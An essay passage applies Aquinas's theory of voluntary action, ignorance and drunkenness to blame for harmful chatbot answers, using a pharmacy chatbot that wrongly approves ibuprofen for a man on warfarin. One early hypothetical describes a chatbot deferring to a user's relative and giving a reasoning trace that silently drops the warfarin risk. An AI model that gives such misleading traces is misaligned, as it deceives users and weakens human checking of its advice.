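Suppose the customer asks a chatbot that writes a trace whether she can take ibuprofen and acetaminophen together. The trace covers the drugs' different mechanisms, their maximum doses and the question of alcohol, and ends with the answer that most adults can combine them. This is a recall question, so the chatbot very likely had the answer available before the trace began and would probably have given the same one without it. The second reading fits this case best. A pharmacist who recited the textbook on both drugs before saying yes would have deliberated no more than the one who went on counting tablets.

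Now suppose that the customer is seventy, takes warfarin, once had a stomach ulcer, and wants something for her back so that she can dance at her granddaughter's wedding on Saturday. The trace works backward from that end to something she can do at once, as Aquinas says counsel does. It rules out ibuprofen because of the warfarin and the ulcer, turns to acetaminophen, notes that regular high doses can strengthen warfarin's effect, and settles on a modest dose and a call to her doctor today. If a researcher changed the line about warfarin, the advice might well change too. This is the best case for the first reading, though it still lacks anyone besides the customer who wants her to dance.

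Suppose, finally, that she adds that her son, a nurse, thinks ibuprofen is fine, and the chatbot now recommends ibuprofen in a trace that discusses only doses. The trace is now a poor guide to why the model gave this advice, and the customer cannot tell this from reading it. But she can print it and take it to the pharmacist, who can notice that it no longer mentions warfarin and ask about it before selling her the tablets, without knowing what went on in the network.

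## Who answers for an output that is not a choice

Confessors graded acts by advertence and consent to settle blame, and the Catholic conditions for mortal sin serve the same purpose. In his theology thesis *What I Have Done and What I Have Failed to Do*, Kiblinger (2022) explains that "full knowledge and complete consent" is meant to capture the idea that a person is truly responsible for what they did. He thinks the wording does this badly and would replace it with criteria from recent philosophy, but he does not dispute its purpose.

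If a language model's direct answer is not a human act, these grades do not apply to it. A half-asleep pharmacist who gives dangerous advice commits a light fault, but a model that gives the same advice commits none. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a group of North American scholars whom the Vatican brought together, says that an AI's developers determine its ends and that it cannot refuse a task it has been programmed to perform. Chatbots refuse requests every day, but a Thomist can reply that these refusals also come from training.

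Someone may still be at fault when an output is not a choice. A loose roof tile makes no choice when it falls, but the builder may be to blame. In such cases, Thomists ask whether the harm was voluntary in its cause, meaning that it resulted from an earlier choice or neglect for which someone is responsible.

### The helmsman

Aquinas gives the basis for this idea in question 6, article 3, where he asks whether something can be voluntary without any act. He answers that things proceed from the will directly when it acts and indirectly when it fails to act. In New Advent's translation, the sinking of a ship "is set down to the helmsman" because he stopped steering.

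Aquinas holds agents responsible for the results of not acting only when they "can and ought to act". A helmsman whose rudder has snapped is not responsible for the loss of the ship, because he cannot steer. Nor is a passenger who is an excellent sailor, even if he would have saved the ship by steering it, because nobody entrusted it to him.

An objector says that a voluntary act requires knowledge, which is itself an act, so nothing can be voluntary in someone who does nothing. Aquinas replies that the person need only be able to consider the matter, and that not considering it when it is time to do so is voluntary. A helmsman who sails onto a well-known reef therefore cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not think about it.

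The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* states explicitly that a bad effect is imputable only if the agent could have foreseen and avoided it, as when a drunken driver kills someone. The agent need not have actually foreseen it, since the Catechism also holds people responsible for accidents that result from their ignorance of traffic laws. Together with Aquinas's article, this gives three conditions for responsibility: the person could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

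### Ignorance and drink

Most people who cause harm through a machine will say that they did not know. In article 8, Aquinas describes an archer who takes proper precautions but kills a passerby he did not know was there. His ignorance makes the killing involuntary. The case is different if a man prefers not to know so that he will have an excuse, which Aquinas calls affected ignorance. The same is true if he neglects to learn what he ought to know, or if passion or habit keeps him from thinking of what he does know.

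What a person ought to know depends partly on their position. In question 76, included in the Thomistic Institute's *Of the Causes of Sin, in Particular*, Aquinas says that nobody is generally bound to know the theorems of geometry, but everyone must know what concerns their own duty or state. Ignorance that no amount of study could overcome is "invincible" and is not a sin. Aquinas counts neglecting to learn "through stress of work" as indirectly voluntary, so being busy is no excuse. Ignorance from laziness lessens the fault without removing it, whereas deliberate ignorance seems to make it worse. The neglect is a sin when the person ought to have been learning, which may be long before anyone is hurt.

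Aquinas applies this to drink in New Advent's *Drunkenness*. A drunk man's reason is fettered, so what he does while drunk may be involuntary. If he got drunk without fault, for instance because he did not know the wine was strong, he is excused entirely. Aquinas thinks this may have been true of Lot, who in Genesis commits incest while drunk. If a man is at fault for getting drunk, the wrong he then does is voluntary because his drinking was, but less so than if he had done it sober. Aquinas quotes Augustine's remark that Lot's guilt should be measured by his drunkenness and not by the incest.

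The drunk man's case is probably the closest of Aquinas's cases to a chatbot's harmful answer, because a deliberate act leads to an undeliberate event that does the damage. But the same man drank and struck the blow, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from a machine that some people trained, others put on a website, and someone else consulted, so the conditions have to be applied to each of these people.

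### A wrong answer about warfarin

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website and turns off the reasoning step to speed up replies. A woman tells it that her father takes warfarin and has hurt his back, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The chatbot immediately replies that he can, with food, up to the dose on the packet. He takes it for a week and ends up in the hospital with a bleeding stomach.

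Nobody at the company that trained the model foresaw that sentence. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* notes that the best AI systems tend to be the least controllable and transparent. If foresight meant predicting a particular answer, developers would almost never have it, and they would become easier to excuse as their systems improved.

Aquinas does not require this much of a drinker. A man who knowingly gets drunk runs the risk of sinning, even if he does not know whom he will insult or hit. Grisez makes a similar point in an appendix on the voluntary in cause in *Christian Moral Principles*. Someone who expects, with greater or lesser probability, that a choice will lead him to do wrong later is already partly responsible for that wrong, even if he never commits it. Grisez is writing about a person's own later conduct, so applying his point to a machine's output is an inference,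 but his reasoning about probability still applies.

Developers often have this kind of foresight. If one in ten thousand of a model's answers about drugs is dangerous and customers ask a million such questions, about a hundred of the answers will be dangerous, although nobody can say which ones. The AI Research Group draws a similar distinction for venial sins, since Aquinas thought a person could avoid any one of them but not all of them. It also mentions early modern Jesuits who compared such regularities to repeated rolls of dice.

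Nobody fully understands how a large network reaches its answers, but this excuses developers less than it may seem to. Their ignorance is largely invincible for now, so it is not a fault in itself, but they know that they are ignorant. Aquinas excuses a drinker who did not know that his wine was strong, but he would hardly excuse one who drank a whole bottle that he knew had no label. Developers can also find out how often a network gives bad advice about warfarin without understanding how it works, by asking it several thousand questions about the drug and having pharmacists mark the replies. A company that sells a model for medical use has a duty to do this or to make sure that someone does.

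Experience also removes the excuse of ignorance. Aquinas says that a man cannot get drunk repeatedly without doing so knowingly, because he has often felt the strength of wine and his own weakness for it. A developer that has received twenty reports of the same error is in a similar position.

Whether the developer had a duty to prevent this particular harm depends on what it knew about the customer. Aquinas says that a man who invites another to drink is excused if he does not know that his guest is someone whom the drink will make drunk. A developer that sold a general model with a clear warning against unsupervised medical use could make a similar defense, but not if its engineers helped the pharmacy set up the chatbot. Aquinas adds that when both host and guest know, neither is excused, so neither the developer's fault nor the pharmacy's cancels the other.

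The pharmacy chain is the most clearly responsible of the three, because advising customers about medicines is its job. It employs people who know that customers on warfarin will ask about painkillers and that the wrong answer can cause bleeding. It could easily have prevented the harm by turning on the reasoning step, testing the chatbot on common interactions, making it ask about other medicines, or sending every question that mentioned a blood thinner to a pharmacist. If the managers skipped the tests because they were rushing to launch, this is Aquinas's neglect through stress of work. If they skipped them to avoid having bad results on file, this is affected ignorance, which is worse.

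Aquinas's conditions apply to persons, so saying "the company is responsible" leaves open which people in it are responsible. A manager who decided to launch without tests could have prevented the harm and had a duty to do so. A junior engineer who warned the manager and was overruled may have foreseen the harm more clearly than anyone but, like the passenger on the ship, was not in control. An engineer who saw the danger and kept quiet would be harder to excuse, because he could have spoken up and doing so was probably part of his job.

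The woman had much less chance of foreseeing the harm. She is no more bound to know about drug interactions than about geometry, and she sensibly asked a pharmacy and mentioned the warfarin. If the page carried a notice telling customers on prescription medicines to speak to a pharmacist, and she read it, she had some warning and an easy way to act on it. A nurse asking the same question for a patient would be in a different position, because her office requires her to know about warfarin or check a proper source.

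### Accepting an answer without attention

Suppose the woman was watching a film on television when the reply appeared. It read smoothly, had the tone of a leaflet, and said yes. She briefly wondered why it had not mentioned the warfarin, but then something happened in the film and she put the phone down. Her acceptance of the answer looks like a semi-deliberate act because she withdrew her attention from the question, whereas the chatbot may have had no attention to withdraw.

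If so, it is a light fault at most, as Prümmer and colleagues hold for any sin done with defective advertence. The Catechism also lists inadvertence and habit among the things that can lessen or remove responsibility. A serious result does not make her inattention a serious fault. But she did have the doubt, and Aquinas says that failing to consider something when it is time to do so is voluntary. She would be more to blame if she had ignored the doubt because she wanted the answer to be yes and did not want to drive to the pharmacy in the rain.

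Accepting an answer quickly is not always careless. An experienced pharmacist who passes on an answer because it agrees with what she knows has judged it in a moment, like the scribe forming his letters. The woman could not do this because she had nothing to compare the answer with. Fluent prose makes it hard for her to notice that she has not judged the answer, since a wrong answer may read as easily as a right one and give her no reason to stop.

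A claims clerk who approves three hundred AI-written letters a day will soon approve them without reading them. The AI Research Group holds that people remain responsible for the habits and skills they develop, even though these make their conduct predictable. This is fair to a clerk who could read the letters and has stopped bothering, but much less fair to one whose employer allows him eight seconds for each letter. The Research Group warns that multitasking and constant demands for quick responses threaten to turn life into "a series of knee-jerk reactions". The manager who set the eight-second target chose the conditions in which the clerk would stop paying attention, so a false accusation in one of those letters is voluntary in its cause for the manager, and perhaps only slightly the clerk's fault.

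### Harms that nobody could be blamed for

The opposing worry is that a system may do harm even when careful people have met all their obligations. An article in the National Catholic Reporter uses the philosophers' term for this, a responsibility gap, in which no person or machine seems morally responsible for what an AI system did. In the pharmacy's case, the developer would have tested the model and published its weaknesses, the pharmacy would have added its own checks, and the woman would have read the reply attentively, but an unusual phrasing of the question would still have produced the wrong answer.

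A Thomist can accept that nobody is to blame in such a case. Aquinas's archer took due precaution and a man still died, and Aquinas does not look for somebody else to blame. If the model is not an agent, the chatbot's bad advice has no adviser in the usual sense, and it needs a culprit no more than a stray arrow does. It may seem to need one because advice normally comes from an adviser.

In many apparent gaps in responsibility, several people are also slightly at fault. A developer tested a little too quickly, a manager trusted the vendor's figures, and a customer ignored a doubt. Since Aquinas measures guilt by the earlier act and not by the harm, each may have only a small share of the guilt even though a man nearly died. People who expect the blame to be as great as the injury will think some of it is missing.

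These replies do not remove the worry, because the victim's hospital bill is the same whoever is to blame. In discussing drunkenness, Aquinas mentions Pittacus, an ancient lawgiver who punished assaults more severely if the attacker was drunk. Aristotle thought Pittacus was considering how to prevent wrongs, not the leniency that drunk people deserve. Aquinas reports this without treating the harsher penalty as a measure of guilt. Similarly, a legislature could make pharmacies pay for harm their chatbots cause, whether or not anyone was negligent, without claiming that anyone had sinned.

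*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* assumes for the sake of argument that some sophisticated systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether certain people could take responsibility for the harm simply by performing a speech act. Aquinas's conditions suggest that a declaration can give someone a duty but cannot give them foresight or power they lacked. A captain gives a sailor a duty by handing him the helm, and a pharmacist who agrees to supervise the chatbot from Monday has a duty from Monday. If she announces on Friday that she takes responsibility for an answer the chatbot gave the previous week, she may bind herself to apologize or to help the family, but she does not become guilty of the answer.

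The National Catholic Reporter article draws instead on medieval debates, from Aquinas to Duns Scotus, about God's responsibility for what human beings do. In its analogy, designers supply something like the system's intellect, managers and users constrain it further, and all of them share responsibility. This describes the division of labor well but is a poor guide to blame. Developers do not know exactly what they have made, as God does in Aquinas's account. And someone who thinks that a model has no intellect cannot treat its relation to its developers like a creature's relation to God.

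A more serious difficulty is that a developer can always prevent its model's errors by not releasing it, just as a helmsman can avoid every reef by staying in port. The condition that the harm could have been prevented is therefore almost always met, and most of the disagreement will be about whether the developer had a duty to prevent it. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez says that people may accept some foreseen harms as side effects, but not selfishly, and may not bring about effects they have a duty to avoid. He gives the example of firefighters, who try to minimize loss of life and do not always fight fires in the easiest way. A chatbot that gives sound advice to thousands of people who cannot reach a pharmacist at midnight may be worth releasing even though it will sometimes be wrong. But a company that could halve its chatbot's dangerous answers at small cost, and prefers to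 keep the money, is accepting other people's injuries for its own benefit.

### Leaving out the reasoning step

The chain's decision to turn off the reasoning step was a human act, whether or not the chatbot's answer was one. If Aquinas is right that no individual deliberate act is morally indifferent, the circumstances of that decision made it either good or bad.

Turning off a model's reasoning isn't wrong in itself. Aquinas thinks a man who knowingly gets drunk does wrong even if nothing bad follows, because he deprives himself of the reason by which he does good and avoids sin. Turning off a reasoning trace deprives the model of nothing like that unless the trace is real deliberation by a subject that can deliberate, and the experiments on traces do not show that it is. The decision matters because of its effect on the customers.

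The effect of skipping the reasoning trace on a pharmacy's customers depends on the questions they ask. Skipping it on simple recall questions, to save them a few seconds, does them no harm. On questions that combine age, illness and several medicines, skipping it carries a risk that the pharmacy ought to know about. But the pharmacy cannot assume that reasoning is safer, since in Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios it also made models less likely to protect an absent person. The managers have a duty to compare the two settings on the questions their customers ask, and to choose the faster one only if it is safe enough.

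Without traces, a pharmacist who reviews a sample of the chatbot's replies each morning has one less place to look for a recurring fault before it hurts more customers.

Many companies will never consciously decide whether their model runs with reasoning on or off, because they accept the vendor's default. The AI Research Group discusses defaults of this kind when it asks how a supermarket should arrange its shelves. Something has to go at the end of the aisle, and shoppers are more likely to buy whatever is there, so the manager is responsible for whether it is candy or fruit. A vendor must likewise ship its model with reasoning on or off, and it knows that most customers will not change the setting. A small clinic that never opened the settings page may have been negligent, but the vendor chose the default for all such clinics.
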